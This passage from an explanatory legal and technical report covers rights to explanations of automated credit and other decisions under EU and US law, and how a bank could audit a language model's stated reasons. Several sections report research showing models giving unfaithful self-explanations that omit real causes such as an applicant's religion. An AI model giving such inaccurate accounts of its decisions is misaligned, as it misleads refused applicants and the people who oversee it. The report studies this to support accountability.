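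CK got less help with checking the explanation. The Viennese court had asked whether she must receive enough information to tell whether the decision was really based on the reasons given. The CJEU answered this together with other questions and did not grant her everything on the expert's list. It noted that she has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct. It also held that if the real profile differed from the result the agency had given her, the agency had to explain the difference.

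### Trade secrets and complexity

A controller that regards some of the information as a trade secret, or as containing other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore be able to inspect a scoring formula that the applicant never sees. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

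Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, use Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the system itself. The CJEU's judgment sets out a procedure for dealing with secrecy and requires plain language for readers without technical knowledge. For complexity, which is the main difficulty with a language model, its only rule is that the controller must explain the decision anyway.

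### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU has not changed either article since the judgment, but it is considering amendments in the Digital Omnibus, the bill that also included the proposal to repeal the P2B Regulation. The European Commission's proposal would let companies refuse abusive requests for access to personal data or charge for them, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would also move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

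In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early draft from the Council of the EU appeared to drop the change to Article 22. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and that any line of the text could still change in the negotiations that follow.

### A second right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, which is the body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, sets four conditions:

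- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is high-risk and is listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, education and credit. Critical infrastructure is on the list too, but Article 86 excludes it.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

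The word "solely" does not appear, so the right can apply even if an employee made the final decision. The last condition refers to the person's own view, so applicants apparently don't have to prove harm before asking for an explanation.

Under Article 86, the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". For example, the system might have scored each application, with an employee reviewing only those near the threshold. "Main elements" is vaguer, and could mean the causes of this decision or the criteria the deployer applied. Article 86 lacks the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", so a bank might argue that the loan officer's own justification is enough. But the explanation must also be "clear and meaningful", and a list of factors that made no difference to the decision would not easily fit that description.

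Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where EU law already provides the same right. Someone who can get an explanation under the GDPR must therefore rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters most for decisions that a person makes with substantial help from an AI system, because the GDPR right may not cover them.

### Two readings of Article 86

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) reads the article broadly. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must enable consumers to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. The deployer would have to disclose the system's purpose, the specific personal data and other inputs it used, and how these led to the outcome. The explanation should also let consumers find out whether the deployer failed to tell them about the system or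 to have a human oversee it effectively. BEUC wants deployers to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons whenever they refuse to provide one.

BEUC bases much of this on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, claiming that Article 86 uses the same wording as the GDPR. The wording is similar, but the GDPR requires meaningful information about a system's logic, whereas Article 86 requires meaningful explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements. BEUC's argument from the purpose of the right is stronger, since people who don't know what went wrong can hardly use their right to complain. But Article 86 does not expressly require deployers to reveal their own possible infringements. BEUC accepts that the text needs clarifying and asks for official guidelines, then new legislation if those aren't enough.

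In *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social ministry, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) agree that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. They are more cautious about what Article 86 requires. They note that it gives companies no detailed instructions on what to disclose, so they draw on the GDPR and its case law. When they wrote in February 2025, no court had interpreted Article 86, but a first request for a ruling had reached the CJEU in the Yettel Bulgaria case.

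### When Article 86 applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved the starting date of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of their developers and deployers.

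Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it and the act's general starting date applies. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu gives that date as 2 August 2026. Two law firms support this reading, although both use the act's transparency rules as their example rather than Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

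Formally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but an applicant whom a bank refuses today may be unable to use it. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the act. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed the article too if they had wanted to.

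Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle because it exempts operators, including deployers, if their high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III's starting date, unless the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026, since the starting date is 2 December 2027, and it removes the Article 86 duty along with the others. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one unit on the market in time is enough for all units of the same type and model, so the exemption can also cover later copies of an existing system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

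The exemption's literal wording favours the bank, so Article 86 may be of little practical use until at least December 2027. An applicant could still argue that the exemption was never meant to take away an individual's right against a bank, because the amending regulation's recitals explain it mainly in terms of what developers must do before selling a system, such as certification.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

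Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, the adverse-action notice must contain the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty applies whether an employee, a scoring formula or a language model made the decision.

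The notice must give the principal reasons. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

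Regulation B therefore requires lenders to state the actual causes of a decision, even when they are poor justifications. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention that dog ownership correlates negatively with creditworthiness. If a lender refused someone mainly because its model counted owning a dog against them, "dog ownership" would be the accurate reason to put in the notice, while "insufficient income" would be false, even though it sounds more sensible. The applicant might find the accurate reason absurd, but could then challenge it.

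Identifying the principal reason depends on a comparison, and the commentary allows lenders to choose among several. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
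|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 20 | 32 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant falls 15 points short on income and 8 on time in the job, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 18 and 20, so time in the job is the main reason. Both answers are accurate, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to know what would have been enough to pass.

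The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm lowered someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

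Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw more easily than a regulation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing a circular should check its current status. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California finalised rules on automated decision-making technology under its consumer privacy act in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as providing or denying loans, housing, education, jobs or healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules require businesses to notify consumers beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. If a consumer asks, the business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed the consumer's information to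 produce its output, and how that output affected the decision. This is closer to requiring the business to explain what caused the decision than to requiring a list of general criteria.

California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The state's privacy act also exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what people give a bank when they apply for a personal loan. So although lending is on California's list of significant decisions, many borrowers will still have to rely on Regulation B.

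### A loan refused with a language model's help

Suppose a bank gives an applicant's file to a language model. The model recommends refusal and writes that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. A loan officer reads this and refuses the loan.

In the EU, the applicant's rights depend on how the officer used the model's recommendation. If the officer routinely follows the model, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the recommendation itself counts as an automated decision. That ruling was about a numerical score, though, so a court would have to extend it to written advice. If the recommendation does count as an automated decision, the bank would have to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the officer examined the file independently and could easily have disagreed, Article 22 probably does not apply, but the applicant could still ask for a copy of their personal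 data.

Article 86 is meant to cover such cases. Hospes and colleagues place credit scoring within Annex III, but the annex lists systems by their intended purpose, so a bank might claim that its general-purpose assistant falls outside it because the assistant wasn't designed to assess borrowers. That defence will be weak once Article 25, one of the act's postponed provisions, applies. Article 25 treats a company that puts such an assistant to a high-risk use as the system's provider, with the duties of a developer.

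In the United States, a bank that refuses credit owes the applicant its specific principal reasons, however much its loan officer contributed to the decision. If the officer decided by personal judgment, the reasons must come from the factors the officer actually reviewed. If a scoring system was also used, the reasons must come from whichever component the applicant failed, the scoring system or the officer's judgment.

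If the bank copies the model's stated reason into its letter, the letter may be wrong. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found that an applicant's religion can affect a model's loan decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. If religion changed the decision, a letter giving debt as the reason would be inaccurate under Regulation B, and the refusal itself could be unlawful discrimination. In the EU, Article 22 generally forbids automated decisions based on sensitive data such as religious beliefs. The bank is responsible for the letter, even if a model drafted it. These rules do not normally require the company that developed the model to explain anything to the applicant.

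### The moisturizer recommendation

The shopper who asked ChatGPT for a good moisturizer has almost none of these rights, because a recommendation to buy CeraVe does not change their legal position. They can still buy another cream or none. The table compares the two cases.

| Rule | Who must explain | What they must explain | Refused loan | Moisturizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Controller | Causes: the procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, if the decision counts as solely automated | No |
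| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The system's role and the decision's main elements, which may be causes or criteria | In principle, but existing systems are probably exempt for now | No |
| Regulation B | Lender | Causes: the specific principal reasons | Yes, for US applicants | No |
| California's rules | Business using the technology | Mainly causes: how the system produced its output and how the business used it | From January 2027, unless an exemption applies | No |

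A shopper in the EU does have the ordinary right of access to personal data. If ChatGPT has saved a memory about eczema, the shopper can ask OpenAI for a copy and have any errors corrected. The copy would reveal one possible influence on the recommendation, but not whether the memory had any effect.

A recommendation could occasionally affect someone seriously enough to fall under Article 22. The EU guidelines that the CJEU cites in its judgment give the example of a person in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees advertisements for high-interest loans. Under those guidelines, most targeted advertising has a less significant effect. An unsolicited loan advertisement is also very different from a requested opinion on face cream.

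The cream recommendation falls outside these rules for reasons other than price, since CK's case concerned only €10 a month. If an online shop's assistant recommended CeraVe and an automated credit check then refused the shopper an instalment plan to pay for it, the shopper could have a right to an explanation of the refusal, but not of the recommendation.

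## Which explanation duties can be met and checked

A bank that copies a language model's stated reason into a refusal letter is relying on that self-explanation to be faithful. The case against allowing this runs as follows:

1. Explanation duties exist so that people can check, contest or correct a decision.
2. An explanation serves this purpose only if it tracks what moved the decision.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a self-explanation does so.
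4. A self-explanation alone therefore does not discharge the duty.

### How well the premises hold up

Both the CJEU and BEUC tie these duties to people's ability to challenge a decision, and few people dispute that purpose. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, makes the same link for public bodies' duty to give reasons. In the United States, lawmakers also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). The argument applies only to duties to explain a particular decision, not to rules about ranking parameters.

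The second premise needs a qualification, because an unfaithful explanation might still help an applicant by accident. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of her postcode but tells her that her debts are too high. She may pay off the debts, apply again and be refused again. If the letter also quotes a wrong income figure, she can correct it, but the correction would not change the decision.

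Even an explanation that tracks the decision may not show people how to change it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets exceed the $100,000 limit and they own a suitable home, and either fact bars them. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained the refusal by citing only the assets. That reason is true and it did apply, but a family that acted on it would be refused again because of the home. To show applicants how to qualify, an explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from every independent ground for refusal. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V examined, for at least 95% of the possible refusals with several grounds, no single correct reason would be enough.

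Experiments have shown that models sometimes omit the factor that changed their answer, and that readers cannot tell from the text when this has happened. This supports the third premise, which does not claim that self-explanations are usually wrong. If the model's stated reason happens to be accurate, the bank's letter is accurate too. The conclusion should therefore be that a bank that has only the self-explanation cannot show that it has complied.

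### The reasons officials give

The most serious objection is that human officials do no better. Sarid and Ben-Zvi hold that administrative law calls for reasons the decision-maker actually considered. In reply, Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, point out that nobody can trace a decision through an official's brain either. Administrative law requires reasons that connect the decision to the law, and on their view only the quality of those reasons matters. They add that people fit explanations to their decisions afterwards, which is a major reason the law requires reviewable reasons.

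The objection is strongest where the law fixes the outcome. A court can compare the family's assets with the limit without knowing anything about the software, and if the family is over the limit, the refusal is lawful whatever caused it. A private lender has much more freedom because no statute lists who must get a loan. It can often find a respectable reason for either answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the same debt ratio in Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues' loan experiment. A reader who saw only one letter might accept either reason.

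Courts do not always accept a good justification either. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled on the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But according to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross had taken steps to add the question a week into the job, with no concern for that act, and his staff had tried to get requests from other agencies. The Court rejected the stated rationale as contrived even though it was "reasonable and reasonably explained", in the words of Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The majority wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", as quoted in Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*.

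That ruling shows that the real basis of a decision can matter even when the official justification is sound. But it is only a partial answer to Slosser and Olsen, because it concerned a pretext, and a model's explanation can omit a cause without any intent to deceive. US courts also rarely examine whether an agency's stated reasons were its real ones.

Slosser and Olsen would judge generated reasons by something like a Turing test, in which the reasons pass if readers can't tell them from an official's. This test measures plausibility, so a model that had learned to write like a careful official would pass even if it decided on some other basis.

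Other legal scholars disagree about how far to trust generated reasons. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, see a strong case for excluding generative AI's outputs from administrative decisions, because predicting the next token differs from identifying the grounds for a decision. *Potentials and challenges of large language models (LLMs)* is more permissive, describing when an authority could meet its duty with generated reasons, but it stresses human oversight. That oversight may be weak in practice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) warns that AI could give overworked decision-makers recommendations, complete with reasons, that are easy to rubber-stamp.

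There is also a practical reason to demand more of a model's explanations than of an official's. A bank can rerun a model on the same application hundreds of times with a different postcode, but it can't make a loan officer forget the application and decide it again. It is therefore feasible to require the bank to check the model's stated reason.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A second objection is that an explanation can be useful as an argument to examine, whatever its origin. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model could lay out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Both this view and the idea that explanations help people contest decisions depend on people being able to use such arguments well.

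In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Each participant answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six and wrong on four. Each group had 20 people. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's correct answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right one.

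| Task | What people saw besides the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

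The rates of 16.2% and 37.5% represent 13 and 30 corrected errors, out of 80 in each group. The paper's first version, *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision with a new title and a more cautious conclusion. Differences in error correction across the four kinds of support tested on the puzzles were not statistically significant (p = .055). The group given explanations also saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the group given probabilities saw answers from a specialised puzzle-solving network, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot.

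On the LSAT questions, people who saw explanations got 72.5% of answers right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. One likely reason explanations helped here is that readers can check a verbal explanation against a verbal question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to use. Cohen and colleagues caution that the model, the explanations and the probabilities also differed between the tasks. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

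In a smaller puzzle experiment, 27 people answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

Several other studies found that explanations increase reliance without reliably improving judgment. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students in which explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports more reliance on the AI and no meaningful gain in average accuracy. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes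 people screening entries to a competition for social projects. Recommendations alone improved their decisions, while adding a written explanation made them more compliant without improving the outcome.

Giving arguments for and against an answer may work better than giving only arguments for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, with AI answers that were right half the time. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation in favour of the answer raised these figures to 75% and about 58%. With arguments for and against, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

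Palod and colleagues' data weakly support their conclusion that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with two-sided explanations and 53.8% with none, but each group made only about 200 judgments, so the difference is little more than one standard error. People who read the model's full reasoning trace also scored 60.4%.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for answer engines. Crowd workers compared two answers to the same question, one better than the other, and said which they trusted more. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing explanations and in 165 after. The explanations covered sources, support for individual statements, or missing aspects of the topic. Links from statements to sources caused the most switches to the better answer, 27 out of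 69.

Every explanation in that study was truthful by design. The worse answer might carry a notice that it "has no traceable origin", which answer engines are unlikely to display unprompted. The experiment therefore shows how accurate disclosure could help readers, rather than how self-explanations affect them. The sample was also narrow, since six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the comparisons. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) similarly found that when a chatbot linked its claims about data to the steps of the analysis, correct claims tended to seem more accurate to readers and incorrect ones less so.

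Explanations seem to help most when readers can compare them with something else, such as a passage, a source or the steps of an analysis. A refused applicant can check the facts in a letter but has nothing to compare with the claim that those facts caused the refusal. None of these studies asked people to contest a decision about themselves, so the effect of a convincing but unfaithful refusal letter is unknown, though it could well persuade some applicants not to complain.

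### Five possible duties

If a self-explanation is not enough, a law could require something else. The table lists five possible duties, roughly from easiest to hardest to impose on existing language models.

| Duty | Method | Cost | Who can check | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose inputs, sources, instructions and commercial ties | Log what the model received and release it with relevant contracts | Storage and privacy review | Auditors with access to servers and contracts; users in part | Omit a component or bury the important line |
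| Test one decision by changing its inputs | Rerun it many times with altered facts | Hundreds of model calls | Anyone with the full input and the same model version | Pick convenient facts, wordings or comparison values |
| Publish error rates for explanations | Test a random sample of decisions | Tens of thousands of calls | An auditor who draws the sample | Pick easy cases or a lenient measure, or train the model on the test |
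| Let an inspectable model decide and a language model only describe | Calculate the reasons from the decision rule and check the text against them | A new decision system, possibly a less accurate one | Anyone with the rule and the inputs | Feed the rule a score from an opaque model |
| Give a complete causal account of a large network | None exists | Unknown | Nobody today | Present a partial trace as complete |

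Disclosure is feasible now because the records exist or are easy to keep. It can reveal influences that would not appear in any self-explanation. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for use after a model has wrongly decided a loan application. The model is instructed to decide again and write to the applicant in a "polite, encouraging tone", as though this were the first evaluation. An applicant who saw that instruction would read the letter differently. But a full log shows only what could have influenced a decision, and the company that deploys a model may not have complete records because the provider may have added its own instructions. Neither company can list what the training text contributed.

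Testing a decision shows which possible influences affected it. The applicant usually can't run the test because it requires the bank's prompt and the same version of the model. The bank would have to run it or give a regulator access, and keep that version available for as long as applicants can complain.

An error rate depends on what counts as an error. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs the tester compares, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results. If a company publishes an error rate without stating these choices, readers can learn very little from it.

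Outcome-based measures may be more useful to applicants. Arunkumar V had three language models rate explanations of refusals. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations, and scored those that offered a way to change the outcome about the same as those that did not. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model separated the two groups almost perfectly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring whether a justification helps readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A company could publish results on both measures.

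Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points requires checking roughly 384 randomly chosen decisions. At 180 model calls per decision, this would take about 69,000 calls. An applicant could learn from the result how often the bank's explanations fail, but not whether the explanation she received was one of the failures.

The surest way to get accurate reasons is to make the decision with a scorecard or a short decision tree, because software can then calculate exactly which facts led to a refusal. A language model can put those facts into plain words, an arrangement that Cao and colleagues proposed for grocery recommendations. The wording still needs checking, since Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model can omit or invent causes when it describes another system's output. In Arunkumar V's tests, three small models that received the full list of reasons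 cited enough of them to show how a refusal could be reversed in 95% of cases on average.

This arrangement can be inspected only as far as its inputs can. Suppose one of the five entries on a bank's scorecard is a "reliability score" that a language model assigns after reading the applicant's bank statements. The bank could truthfully write that the reliability score was too low, but the applicant still wouldn't know why.

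Nobody can currently give a complete causal account of a large language model's decision. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, but only partially and approximately, and a loan decision involves far more. A law that required a complete account would in effect ban large networks from the decisions it covered, or encourage companies to pass off a simplified account as complete.

### Auditing one refused loan

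The following invented example shows what testing a single decision involves. A language model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant has too much debt and a short credit history. The application contains eight factors. The bank changes one at a time to the typical value for applicants who narrowly passed, and runs each version 20 times. It also runs the original application 20 times:

calls = (1 + 8) × 20 = 180

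| Change to the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Lower existing debt | 4 |
| Different postcode | 8 |
| Higher income | 13 |
| Smaller loan | 14 |
| Longer credit history | 15 |
| Longer time in job | 16 |
| No missed payments | 17 |
| Different loan purpose | 18 |

If the bank divides the usual 5% error rate by its eight comparisons and uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a factor passes only if refusals fall from 18 to 9 or fewer. Debt and postcode pass. The self-explanation was therefore right about debt, omitted the postcode and cited a credit history whose effect is uncertain.

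The bank could truthfully write: "The main reasons we identified were your existing debt and your postcode. Our system refused 18 of 20 test copies of your application. When we lowered the debt from $14,000 to $6,000 and changed nothing else, it refused 4 of 20."

The bank's letter could not truthfully promise approval at $6,000, because the system still refused some of those copies. It also could not say that credit history played no part, because twenty runs detect only large effects. If a change truly cut the refusal rate to 50%, there would still be 10 or more refusals 59% of the time, which is too many to meet the threshold. The system also approved the unchanged application in two of the twenty runs, and the bank should probably fix that inconsistency before it works on the letter.

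Five control edits that should not matter, such as reordering the entries, would take another 100 calls. Changing the factors in pairs would take 28 × 20 = 560 calls, bringing the total to 840. At an assumed 3,000 tokens per call and $5 per million tokens, the audit would cost about $12.60, plus staff time. Testing all 256 combinations would take 5,120 calls.

Testing factors in pairs matters most when either one alone is enough for a refusal, as with the family's assets and home. That can't be the case here, because lowering the debt alone usually led to approval.

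Debt and postcode pose the opposite problem. Changing either one often reverses the decision, which suggests that much of their harm to an application comes from the combination. Shanklin and colleagues discuss how a method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, would treat such a case. The method uses Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to divide a joint effect among the factors involved. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice that gives two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

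Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice should guide the choice of method. They do not conclude that one-at-a-time testing is always right, since it misses factors that are each sufficient on their own. They also favour comparing the applicant with people close to the approval threshold, as this example does. A bank that wanted debt to look decisive could instead compare the applicant with someone who had no debt.

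The postcode could cause the bank trouble because it can stand in for ethnicity. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B. That test covers practices that unintentionally harm a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues note that lenders must still give accurate reasons and must not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. So the applicant should still learn about the postcode if the bank included it among the eight factors.

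### What financial regulators say about the limits

Financial regulators have faced this problem longer than most, because banks have to justify their models to supervisors as well as to customers. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a paper called *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) that lists the weaknesses of existing methods, including SHAP and LIME. The explanations may not represent the model's actual decision, may shift drastically after a small change in the data, and may be plausible but misleading. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn against taking a language model's written reasoning at face value.

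The paper, which gives its authors' views and not the bank's, points out that current guidance requires explanations most where they are hardest to provide, because supervisors demand the closest scrutiny of the riskiest models and a lack of explainability makes a model riskier. Relying on outside suppliers adds to the difficulty. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it.

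The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets standards for insurance regulation, gives insurers several options in guidance from July 2025. They could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional ones. They could also deploy a complex model with explanation tools such as SHAP, if they recognise the tools' limits. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, the association suggests that insurers consider a simpler model.

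Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors could accept a model that falls somewhat short of the required explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would regularly test whether outputs stay consistent, monitor them, keep people in charge and be ready to switch the model off. The supposed trade-off between explainability and performance is disputed, and the paper cites a Canadian report that complex models do not always predict better.

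Such a waiver makes sense for a supervisor, who mainly wants to know whether the bank's losses will match its forecasts. Monitoring can show this without an explanation of any single decision. It is much less useful to a refused applicant, because the model's average accuracy doesn't tell her why the bank turned her down. For consumers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest counterfactual statements, such as that a mortgage would have been approved if the applicant's debt had been 15% lower. If the bank used a language model, it would have to rerun the application with the lower debt before it could truthfully say this.
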